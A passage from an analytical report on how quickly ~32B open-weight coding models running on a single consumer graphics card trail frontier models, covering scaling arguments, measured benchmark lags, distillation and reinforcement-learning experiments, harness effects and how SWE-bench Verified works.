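Coding is mostly a skill in Li's sense, but some of it is memory. Programming requires remembering the names of library functions, the order of their arguments, what changed between versions, and what obscure error messages usually mean. Li found that how often web text mentions a fact best predicts whether a model can recall it. Millions of pages use Python's standard library, so a 32B model should have no trouble recalling it, but the model is more likely to make mistakes about the configuration options of a little-used industrial controller.

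The calendar bug described earlier needs almost no recall, because the model is given the source code and the tests. Recall helps more with the machine tool's settings file. Analysts of compiled programs often recognise an encryption method by the fixed numbers in it, or a file format by its first few bytes, and a model that has stored those patterns can skip a long deduction. The famous patterns appear all over the web, but those for less common processors and in-house formats do not, so a larger model probably has an advantage there that the densing law will not reduce.

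A harness can make up for part of a model's missing knowledge by letting it search documentation. This works well when the model can identify what to look up, but less well in reverse engineering, where a model that was not trained on a format may not identify it as something with a name to search for. The search results also have to fit into the working memory available on a single graphics card.

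Developers can also choose which facts a model keeps. In a comment on the critics' post, *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, one reader doubted that the rarest knowledge will be worth training on at all. A 32B model built for programming could leave out facts about *Giselle* and use the space for manuals. Eight gigabytes can hold a lot of manuals, so storage seems unlikely to limit ordinary coding. Whether it would limit reverse engineering is an open question, because neither Li's test nor the densing law's includes anything similar.

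### The shrinking advantage of large models

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) gives another argument for small models, based on diminishing returns to computing power rather than on density records. It compares a frontier developer, whose training spending grows 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" one, whose spending stays at $1,000. Both benefit from better hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold), so the meek developer's effective computing power grows about 4-fold a year and the frontier developer's about 14-fold.

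Loss depends on effective computing power C, measured in arithmetic operations, through an equation fitted to earlier models:

L = 1070 C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is the loss due to the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. If both developers start at $1,000, or about 10²⁰ operations, the gap in loss grows to 0.20 after a little over three years, then starts to shrink. After ten years the frontier developer is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the meek one, but the gap is down to 0.09, and after twenty it is about 0.01. Each tenfold increase in computing power removes about 30% of the remaining loss above 1.7. The frontier developer gets close to 1.7 sooner, so its further gains become tiny while the meek developer is still making larger ones.

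The timing depends heavily on the exponent in the equation. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the gap would keep widening for roughly a decade. The comparison is also between training budgets, whereas a 32B model is limited by its size when it runs, and Alibaba can spend as much as it likes on training one.

Gundlach and colleagues also consider a user with a fixed budget for running models, which is closer to the desktop case. They assume that the number of effective parameters this user can afford grows ninefold a year, based on the slowest price decline that Epoch AI found. Cheaper hardware doesn't help someone who already owns a card, and excluding its effect reduces the growth to about 6.4-fold a year. At that rate, the 23-fold difference between GLM 5.2 and a 32B model would disappear in about 20 months. This is close to the densing law's 16 months, but the 20 months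 is a lower bound because prices also fall for reasons that don't help a model fit into less memory.

Evidence from real models is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, the best models sold at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens have been catching up quickly with the best models overall. But a 32B forecast depends on parameter count rather than price, and when models were grouped by parameter count, the data were inconclusive. If anything, the gap was constant or growing.

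The argument also assumes that all models learn to predict the same fixed body of human text and that algorithmic progress reaches everyone. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for models trained with reinforcement learning, which learn from their own attempts and may acquire skills that no text contains. They also make an exception for contests between adversaries, where each side looks for the situations the other handles worst and a tiny difference in loss could decide the outcome. Most current coding models rely on reinforcement learning, and much security work is adversarial.

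A follow-up paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), shows that the conclusion depends on how performance is measured. It proves that on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of test questions answered correctly, the gap between frontier and meek models eventually shrinks to zero, provided that performance never falls as computing power grows and that the computing power available to both keeps growing exponentially. On a measure without an upper limit, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power, which is very slow.

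The length of task that a model can finish has no upper limit. If each step fails independently with probability ε, the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success is about 0.69/ε. A model that fails 1% of its steps can complete about 69 of them, and one that fails 0.1% can complete about 690, although their accuracy per step differs by only 0.9 percentage points. Fogelson and colleagues describe two engineers who would judge these models differently. One checks the code every few hours and wants as much of it as possible to be right, so the two models look nearly the same. The other wants to hand over the longest job that will probably succeed, so the more accurate model looks ten times as good.

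Scores on Terminal-Bench or SWE-bench cannot exceed 100%, so they suit an engineer who checks an agent's work often. They are less suited to the agent that Engineered Intelligence calls for, which would work through the night. Even on tests with an upper limit, Fogelson and colleagues expect the gap between smaller and larger models to widen before it narrows, and their theorem doesn't predict when the narrowing will start. The theorem also assumes that the smaller model's effective computing power keeps growing, which may not hold for long if the model is fixed at 32 billion parameters.

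## Measured delay between the frontier and models that run on one graphics card

The densing law predicts how long a small model should take to match a large one. Researchers have also measured past lags, which requires no theory about parameters. The lag is the time between when a frontier model first reached a certain score and when a small open-weight model first did.

### From one score to an average

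In the data behind Epoch AI's 2025 study of consumer graphics cards, the best frontier score on the science test GPQA Diamond was 62 until December 2024. That month, OpenAI released o1, which was trained to reason at length before it answers and scored 75. EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the Korean company LG, scored 74 on 15 July 2025, a little over seven months after o1 passed that score.

The lag differs at other scores. Qwen3-32B scored 66.8 in April 2025, less than five months after o1 had passed that mark. No small model in the data had reached 75 by August 2025, so the lag at that score was eight months and still growing. The frontier jumped from 62 to 75 in one release, while small models were climbing through that range over several releases.

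Epoch AI fitted a straight line to each group's record scores over time and averaged the horizontal distance between the two lines, so that the estimate would not depend on any single score. The average lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 6.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 12.4 on LM Arena. An S-shaped curve, which suits percentage scores better, gave very similar results.

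Three of the four lags agree closely, but they aren't independent, because the index included the other two tests. On LM Arena, where the lag was longest, users write their own questions, so a developer can't train a model on the answers. The 12.4-month figure is an average over a period when the lag was shrinking. Gemma 2 27B was the first small model to reach the rating of GPT-4's June 2023 version, and it did so a year later. In July 2025 a 30B Qwen model reached a rating that o1 had passed less than eight months earlier.

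Some of that progress came from hardware, because the study's size limit rose when it moved from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090. A model held at 32B would have gained less. The scores come from leaderboards and developers' reports rather than from tests of 4-bit copies running on the card. Epoch AI warns that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer because of benchmark tuning. None of the four measures tests reverse engineering, so the study gives no lag for that part of the 32B forecasts.

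### Open models of any size

People often quote much shorter lags than these, usually for open models far too large for a desktop. Epoch AI measures this lag on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. In October 2025 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. In May 2026 it put the lag for the year so far at four months. The average gap rose from 7 to 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

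Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described this as a slight widening. The evidence for that is thin, since four months lies well inside the earlier interval and the method had changed. The 2025 figure is an average over all the scores that open models had reached. For the 2026 figure, the researchers took the best open model on each day and calculated how much earlier the frontier had reached that level.

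The definition of "caught up" affects the measured lag more than the difference between the two studies does. Both count an open model as level with a frontier model if its score is not significantly lower. DeepSeek-V2, for example, counts as level with GPT-4 because it scored 125 to GPT-4's 126. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher, the 2026 lag rose from four months to six.

The gap has also varied widely around these averages. In July 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model, and there was no gap for a few weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

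### Public and private tests

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks suggests that these lags are underestimates. It set a threshold at every five percentage points on most of the tests and counted the months between the first closed model to cross each threshold and the first open one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that the open model DeepSeek R1 crossed in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. From about 110 such lags, the analysis estimated that open models of any size were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions are not published.

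The difference most likely arises because developers of open models train them on the public tests, either by leaving test questions in the training data or by using very similar tasks. Closed labs could do the same, but they have more paying customers and therefore more reason to care about other work. If this explanation is right, the lag on a company's own code is probably closer to the lag on private benchmarks, or even longer, because developers also train models on the general kinds of task that private benchmarks contain.

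Other explanations could account for part of the difference. Some testers run Chinese open models through third-party hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and faults in the hosting can lower the scores. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which may have raised its own models' results. The private tests also differ from the public ones in subject as well as secrecy, and they include all three of the reasoning tests. These objections make the eight to ten months less certain, but they probably don't explain all of a nearly twofold difference.

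In the analysis, the gap was also smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. This contradicts the shrinking parity times that Citizen Hacker reports, perhaps because leaving out gaps that have not yet closed makes the most recent lags look short. The 17-benchmark analysis avoids this by dating each lag to the release of the open model that ended it.

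### Catching up in eras

SemiAnalysis divides the history of the gap into three eras and compares the models in each era on four benchmarks from that time. It scales each benchmark so that the best result is 100, then averages the four scores.

In the era of early scaling, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, while Llama 2 70B, the first open model to come near the frontier, scored 39.9. In July 2024, Llama 3.1 405B became the first open model to pass GPT-3.5 Turbo's score. The reasoning era began seven weeks later with o1-preview, and an updated DeepSeek R1 caught up 8.5 months after that. SemiAnalysis dates the current era of agents from the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 caught up 4.8 months later. SemiAnalysis concludes that the time to catch up has halved with each era.

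Three eras are limited evidence for a rule that the catch-up time halves, and the last figure depends on the choice of model. GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests. Open models took six months to pass it. Using GPT-5.2 instead of Opus 4.5, the catch-up time fell by about 30% rather than by nearly half.

More importantly, these catch-up times measure how long open models took to match a fixed target, the model that opened each era. OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average in the current era, compared with every 213 days in the first. When Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026, it was still 7.5 ECI points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, the frontier model by then. Open models can catch up with each old leader faster than before without getting any closer to the current one. This is the main reason to doubt claims of steady convergence,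 even when the catch-up times behind them are accurate.

How models rank can also depend on the choice of tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scores above Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own set of tests, but five points below it on the ECI. SemiAnalysis staff still prefer Fable for daily work.

All of these lags are measured between release dates, but frontier labs often finish a model long before they release it. SemiAnalysis notes that GPT-4 was complete 218 days before its release. The time between a lab first having an ability and the public having it in a small model is therefore longer than any lag in this section.

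### Extending the small-model record into 2026

Epoch AI's consumer-card study ended in August 2025, late in the reasoning era, when small models could already reason and the era of agents had not begun. If SemiAnalysis is right about the cycles, this timing favoured small models. The ECI scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026 include enough small open models to continue the record. The table lists each small open model that set a new high for its size class, with the first frontier model to score at least as high.

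| Small model | Released | ECI | First frontier model at that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 122.4 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 15 months |
| Phi-4 (14B) | December 2024 | 131.0 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 3 months |
| Magistral Small (24B) | June 2025 | 134.2 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 9 months |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 136.8 | o1, December 2024 | 8 months |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | February 2026 | 144.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 11 months |
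| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | April 2026 | 145.0 | o3, April 2025 | 12 months |

Phi-4's three-month lag is partly luck. It scored one point more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. Had it scored one point less, its lag would have been about six months. Excluding Phi-4, the lag fell from 15 months to about 8 and then rose to 12, which is roughly the pattern SemiAnalysis's cycles would produce.

However, the rise could easily be noise. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is 142 to 148 points, which corresponds to a lag of 8 to 16 months. The interval for gpt-oss-20b implies the same range of lags. The list also omits strong dense models, such as Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.6-27B, and adding them might shorten some of the lags.

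The difference in ability that a lag in months represents also depends on how fast the frontier was moving. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for even a third as long. A model that was a year behind in early 2024 was therefore barely behind in ability. Since September 2024 the frontier has gained 14 points a year. Gemma 2 27B's 15-month lag at release amounted to 7.6 points, while the 12-month lag of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B amounted to 13.5.

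### Index scores in late 2026

For most of 2026, small models seemed to be catching up with the frontier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported in April that Qwen3.5 27B scored 42, the same as GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, and that Gemma 4 31B scored 39, the same as GPT-5 at low effort. GPT-5 had come out in August 2025, which suggests a lag of eight months or less, although GPT-5 can reason for longer than it does at those settings.

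The same Gemma model does much worse on the ECI, where it is 7.6 points behind GPT-5 and about level with o1, a lag of more than 15 months. Part of the difference comes from comparing it with GPT-5 at low effort. Small models also have uneven abilities, so the result depends heavily on the mix of tests. On a test that rewards correct facts and penalises invented ones, Gemma 4 31B scored −45 and GPT-5 scored −10, but on agent tasks Qwen3.5 27B beat GPT-5 at medium effort by 55 to 46.

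In August, Artificial Analysis gave Qwen3.8-27B a score of 52 on version 4.1.1 of its Intelligence Index. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, pointed out that this was only one point below the far larger GLM 5.2. The frontier had passed 52 by February at the latest, when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 57 on a slightly earlier version of the index. The lag was therefore at least six months, and probably not much more, since the leading score at the start of the year was 51. Claude Fable 5 led with 60 in August, so the 27B model had 87% of the leader's score.

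By November Artificial Analysis had moved to version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which has harder tests. Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists the same Qwen3.8-27B at 20. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 64.6, so the small model's share of the top score had fallen to less than a third.

| Model | Total parameters | Index, version 5 |
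|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not published | 64.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not published | Second place, between 56.9 and 64.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552B | 33 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Not published | 28 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35B, or 57B with extra tables | 25 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26B | 20 |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 33B | 20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27B | 20 |
| Muse Glimmer | 30B | 6 |

The range for GPT-6.2 Astra follows from its rank, because its predecessor GPT-6 Astra had 56.9.

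Some of the drop since August reflects progress at the frontier, because Fable 5.2 is newer than Fable 5. But Qwen3.8-27B lost 32 points even though the model did not change. The old index still included GPQA Diamond, on which Qwen3.5 27B had already scored 86%, so larger models had little room to score higher. Alibaba may also have tuned its models to the older tests. The scores don't show which explanation is right, but either would mean that the 52 points in August made the model look closer to the frontier than it was.

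Two of the nine tests in version 5 cover programming and none covers reverse engineering, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Models with equal totals can also differ widely in programming ability. Nanbeige4.3-33B scored 30% on a test of command-line work, while Qwen3.8-27B scored 6%.

The 25 points for Qwen4-35B-A3B come from *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 on the model's release on 4 December. According to TrustList's *Qwen4-35B-A3B*, Alibaba's count of 35 billion parameters leaves out about 20 billion in lookup tables for short word sequences and 2 billion that help the model predict several tokens at once. At 4 bits, the full 57 billion parameters take up 28.5 GB, which leaves little working memory on an RTX 5090. Even at 35 billion, the model is over the 34-billion limit in the sample forecast at the start, so the score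 to beat in that forecast is still 20.

Its lead may also be smaller than the five-point gap suggests. Artificial Analysis has a second measure, the Progress Index, which estimates general ability from all of its tests. Its *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)* puts Qwen4-35B-A3B and Inkling 2 Mini level at 300 on this index, and Nanbeige4.3-33B at 299.

### How long the lag is now

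On established public benchmarks, the best open models near 32 billion parameters trail the frontier by roughly 6 to 12 months. The low end comes from the Artificial Analysis index in August 2026 and the high end from the ECI in April. A rough guess for unpublished tests is about 11 to 22 months, assuming small models lose as much ground on them as open models in general do.

The lag in months has shown no clear trend since mid-2025. The difference in ability has probably grown, because frontier models now improve more each month than they did in 2023 or 2024.

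If a small model matches Claude Fable 5.2 on public tests 6 to 12 months after Fable's release, it will do so between May and November 2027. That looks optimistic. Qwen4-35B-A3B is about 40 points behind Fable 5.2 on version 5 of the index. On the older version, Google's small Gemma models rose from 10 points to 39 in the 13 months between March 2025 and April 2026, and part of that gain was the one-time benefit of learning to reason. The two scales are not equivalent, but a small model would probably have to improve faster than Gemma did to match Fable 5.2 by the end of 2027.

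## Experiments that improve a model without enlarging it

The measured lags show how quickly small models have followed the frontier, but not why they improved. Some of the progress came from training new models on more and better text. Since early 2025, several teams have instead kept an existing model at the same size and changed only its later training or its harness. These experiments are the most direct evidence of how much more a model of about 32 billion parameters could do.

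### What can change when the size does not

Post-training, the training that follows the base-model stage, takes two main forms. In distillation, a stronger "teacher" model solves many problems, and the developer keeps the solutions that pass a check and trains the smaller "student" model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the problems itself, and a program rewards it when its answer is right or its code passes the tests.

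The Chinese company DeepSeek described a widely used version of reinforcement learning in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model makes 16 attempts at each question, and each attempt gets a score, its advantage, relative to the others:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose the reward r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If four of the 16 attempts are right, each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58, and training makes the text of the right attempts more likely. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. With this method, a model therefore learns only from problems it solves some of the time. A teacher can supply solutions to the problems it never solves.

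Other methods don't change the parameters. The model can reason for longer, make several attempts, or work in a better harness. Longer reasoning is slow on a home machine. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 8,793 reasoning tokens per answer on a set of competition mathematics problems. At 11 tokens a second, the speed of the 27B model on the Dell machine described earlier, that much reasoning would take about 13 minutes.

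### Distillation against reinforcement learning at 32B

DeepSeek compared the two kinds of post-training on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems. It trained the other on about 800,000 samples generated with DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, without any reinforcement learning.

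| Test | 32B, reinforcement learning | 32B, distillation | DeepSeek-R1, the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

Distillation produced higher scores on every test, by 26 points on AIME and 17 on LiveCodeBench. The student model scored 87% as high as its teacher on LiveCodeBench with about a twentieth of the parameters.

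Both copies have the same starting model and size, so these factors can't explain the difference. But the copies trained on different material, and the comparison doesn't count the computing used to train the teacher, which had its own long run of reinforcement learning. The result is therefore good evidence that a developer with access to a strong teacher should distill from it, but weaker evidence about the limits of reinforcement learning at 32B, because the distilled copy had none. DeepSeek expected that adding it would improve that copy substantially.

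The student also stayed below its teacher on all four tests. If that is typical, distillation is a good way to bring a model to a fixed level of ability, but a poor way to catch up with frontier models that keep improving. DeepSeek calls distillation economical and effective, but says that going beyond human intelligence may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

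### A 3B model with frontier contest scores

In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods in a much smaller model. The team, at the Chinese company Sina Weibo, started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which would fit on a phone. Unnamed "strong teacher models" wrote several solutions to each training problem, and the team trained the small model on those that passed checks. In a second round, the team kept only long solutions to problems that its earlier 1.5B model got wrong at least three times in four.

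Reinforcement learning followed, first on mathematics, then on code, then on science. An extra stage in mathematics gave shorter correct answers a larger reward. The team then trained a single model on correct solutions from the models that each stage had produced. The last stage rewarded the model for following users' instructions.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench v6 | OJBench (contest programming) | GPQA Diamond |
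|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3B | 94.3 | 80.2 | 38.6 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671B | 94.2 | 80.8 | 48.4 | 82.4 |
| GLM-5 | 744B | 95.8 | 85.5 | 55.0 | 86.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Not published | 95.1 | 84.8 | Not reported | 87.0 |

Extra attempts raised the AIME score to 97.1. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, picked out five key claims in each and tried to refute them. Each solution's vote counted in proportion to the fifth power of the share of its claims that survived, so a solution with one failed claim had about a third of the full weight (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

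Xu and colleagues also tested VibeThinker-3B on recent LeetCode programming contests, whose problems were too new to be in its training data. Of its 128 submissions, 123 passed, compared with 122 for GPT-5.2, 111 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 98 for GLM-5. The submissions were four attempts at each of only 32 problems, so small differences in rank mean little. Contests are also a limited measure of programming ability, since VibeThinker-3B placed above Opus 4.6 even though it cannot use tools to open a file or run a test.

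Xu and colleagues argue that reasoning with checkable answers compresses into few parameters, while broad knowledge does not, much as Li found for obscure facts. They don't claim that the model can replace large general ones. The model card, which TerraBytes' *VibeThinker-3B* page reproduces, advises against using the model for autonomous coding because its training included no tool use or agent programming. One user complained that the model's code for numerical routines from research papers was far worse than Qwen3.5 4B's. WeiboAI, the developers' account on Hugging Face, called the criticism fair and said broader real-world coding was not a main target of the release.

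### From contest problems to codebases

A contest problem fits on a page and states everything the program has to do. In a large codebase, the model first has to find which of thousands of files matter, and a fix can break distant parts of the code. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *SWE-Master* that many failures on such tasks come from misunderstanding the codebase rather than from writing bad code. Practice on contest problems mostly trains a model to write good code.

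DeepSeek's results show that little of the improvement carries over to repairing real software. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 share a base model, but R1 had far more reinforcement learning on reasoning. R1 scored 65.9 on LiveCodeBench, about 30 points above V3's 36.2. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairs to real software projects, R1 scored 49.2, about 7 points above V3's 42.0.

DeepSeek attributed the small gain to having done little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because each attempt takes so long to evaluate. A program can test a contest answer in seconds. In a later software-repair experiment in *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the average attempt took more than 15 minutes, nearly all of it spent on the model's own work. The small gain may therefore reflect what DeepSeek trained on more than what a model of a given size can learn.

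### Training on whole repositories

Song and colleagues, at Renmin University of China and the recruitment company BOSS Zhipin, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to repair software. Before this training, the 2024 model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. To produce training data, the team had two larger open-weight models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, attempt thousands of repairs in working copies of real projects. They discarded the failures, the longest runs, and the problems that the larger models always or never solved, which left about 12,600 successful runs.

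Learning from those runs raised the 32B model's score to 57.8%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 61.4%. Most of the gain came from distillation, as the DeepSeek comparison would suggest. The score reached 70.8% when the model made eight attempts at each task and another model predicted which would pass the tests. At least one of the eight was right on 76.2% of tasks, so better selection could have added another five points. Eight attempts take about eight times as much computing as one, which matters to someone with one graphics card.

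Du and colleagues, at Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, trained a newer model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with reinforcement learning alone. They trained it separately in three harnesses, using the same 2,699 tasks each time. Its SWE-bench Verified score rose from 64.0% to 70.4% in OpenHands, from 62.4% to 68.2% in Claude Code, and from 57.2% to 66.6% in OpenCode. Alibaba's next version, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scored lower than the retrained model in all three harnesses.

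These gains are probably slightly overstated, because the team tested the model repeatedly during training and reported its best score, which favours lucky results. On a test of 500 tasks, a score near 70% has a standard error of about two points. Still, the model improved in every harness, and chance alone is unlikely to explain gains of six to nine points.

In OpenHands, the model also reread a file after editing it in 98% of runs, up from 74%, and looked at twice as many files before its first edit. It recovered from failed commands only slightly more often. The average run grew from 43,500 tokens to 90,900, so some of the improvement came from doing more work per task.

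For a wider comparison, *SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists results for several agents built on models of 30 to 32 billion parameters, and *SWE-Universe* (2026) reports reinforcement learning on a 30B model.

| Starting model | Post-training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Distillation, then reinforcement learning (Song and colleagues) | SWE-bench Verified | Under 10% | 61.4% |
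| Qwen3-32B | Supervised training on example runs (SWE-Lego) | SWE-bench Verified | 23.2% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reinforcement learning (DeepSWE) | SWE-bench Verified | 23.2% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Reinforcement learning (*SWE-Universe*) | SWE-bench Multilingual | About 32% | 42.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Reinforcement learning in OpenHands (Du and colleagues) | SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 70.4% |

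The two Qwen3-32B rows roughly repeat DeepSeek's comparison on longer tasks, and training on example runs again beats reinforcement learning. The evidence is weaker here because the two teams used different harnesses. The gap in scores also disappears when the agents get 16 attempts per task, where both score about 59%.

In these experiments, newer starting models gained less on SWE-bench Verified, most likely because Alibaba now includes this kind of training before it releases a model. Adding the experiments' gains to the trend in released small models would therefore count many of them twice.

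### Changing only the harness

A harness can make a large difference when the model has little room in its context window (the text it can take in at once). In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) tested four small open-weight models with 4-bit weights. The control harness kept the full history of the work in the context window and stopped when the window was full. The alternative harness shortened older tool results once the window was half full, warned the model when it repeated itself, and corrected some common command errors.

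With a window of 20,480 tokens, the new settings raised the number of tasks that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. The same settings helped the other three models as well, including Qwen3.8, which went from 32 to 54. But the advantage shrank as the window grew:

| Context window | Solved with full history | Solved with shortened history |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 |
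| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 |

In the smallest window, the better harness recovered about half of the 59 tasks that the model lost for lack of space, but it added nothing when there was plenty of space. By the earlier calculation, an RTX 5090 can hold Qwen3.6-27B with a window of 128,000 tokens, so its owner's results would probably be closer to the last row than to the first. The control was also weak, because many harnesses already shorten or summarise old material.

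Other comparisons found that the choice of harness had little effect on success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) covers two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates differed by at most eight points between harnesses, but tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded on the 642 tasks that every run attempted. The choice of model explained 2.7% and the task 32%.

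Weaker models may depend more on the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, collected published SWE-bench scores for GPT-4o that ranged from 23% to 39% depending on the harness. Scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together ranged only from 73% to 78%. If this pattern is general, a small model will gain less from a good harness as it improves. For someone running a model at home, a good harness's token savings may matter more than the higher score.

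### What could slow the gains

The largest improvements relied on stronger models as teachers. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stopped others from training on their models' outputs, developers of small models would lose their best teachers. They could still use open-weight models, as Song and colleagues did for both of their teachers, because nobody can withdraw a model that has already been downloaded. But open-weight models lag behind the frontier, and small models trained on their outputs would too. Some copying is also hard to prevent. DeepSeek found many answers written by OpenAI's models in the web pages in its training data, though it had not set out to collect them.

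A shortage of computing power could limit the supply of new teacher models. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that provide Chinese companies with significant computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects a year or more between major releases, twice the present interval, if it loses access to such computing power entirely. Moonshot's Kimi models are far too large for a single card, so the effect on 32B models would be mostly indirect, through fewer new open-weight teachers. Post-training a 32B model takes much less computing power than building a model of Kimi's size.

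In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert doubts that limits on distillation will decide the balance between open and closed models. If closed labs gain as much as he expects from seeing how people use their models, developers of models for home use are at a particular disadvantage, because they learn nothing when someone runs a model privately on their own graphics card.

### How much room is left

Existing methods are probably far from exhausted. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gained more than 50 points without added parameters, so its low original score reflected its training more than its size. Du and colleagues improved a 2026 model with only 2,699 tasks, chosen from almost 37,000 candidates.

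To keep improving, a model needs a steady supply of harder tasks. In a random sample of their candidate tasks, the model used for screening never solved 73% and always solved 13%, so it could learn from few of them. Training on such a sample produced no improvement. As a model gets better, some of the tasks that were too hard become useful, while the easy ones stop helping. By the end of the OpenHands run, just over half of the task groups gave no learning signal. *SWE-Universe* describes an attempt to build harder tasks by the million.

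Reverse-engineering ability may have even more room to improve, because none of these training experiments used compiled programs. Some tasks would be easy to check automatically. For example, a developer could compile an open-source program, remove the names, ask the model to reconstruct the code, and test whether the reconstruction behaves like the original. It would be harder to reward a model for working out what an unfamiliar program is for.

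These results make it more likely that a 32B model will match a specific current model. They are much weaker evidence that one will catch up with the frontier as it advances, because the same training can also improve larger models. *SWE-Universe*, for example, also applied its training to Alibaba's flagship Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which then scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified.

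## Coding tests of models near 32 billion parameters

The training experiments measured progress mostly with SWE-bench Verified, the test that developers of small coding models have usually put first in their announcements. By April 2026, the best models with 24 to 35 billion parameters scored nearly as high on it as the frontier models of late 2025, but the gap is much larger on harder tests.

### How SWE-bench Verified works

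Each of the 500 problems starts from a real bug report or feature request for an open-source Python project, which the project's developers later resolved. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix. It can search and edit the files and run commands, then submits a patch, which is a list of lines to add and remove. The calendar bug described earlier would make a typical problem.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the patch is then checked with the project's own tests. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others already passed and should still pass, which catches patches that break something else. The model is not shown the tests, and it gets credit only if all of them pass. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems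 from an older collection and discard those that looked unfair.

The problems come from only 12 projects, and 231 of them come from Django, a toolkit for building websites (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). A model that handles Django well therefore has an advantage on almost half the test. To measure the benefit of familiarity with a project, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, trained a 32B model on about 8,000 example runs in Django's code, none based on the test's problems. On Django problems, it performed as well as the larger model that had produced the examples. Training on twice as many general examples did not achieve this. The specialised training cost about $1,300, which is encouraging for companies that want to train a small model on their own code. The result also means that a high score may not carry over to code the model was not trained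 on.

### Shorter and longer tests

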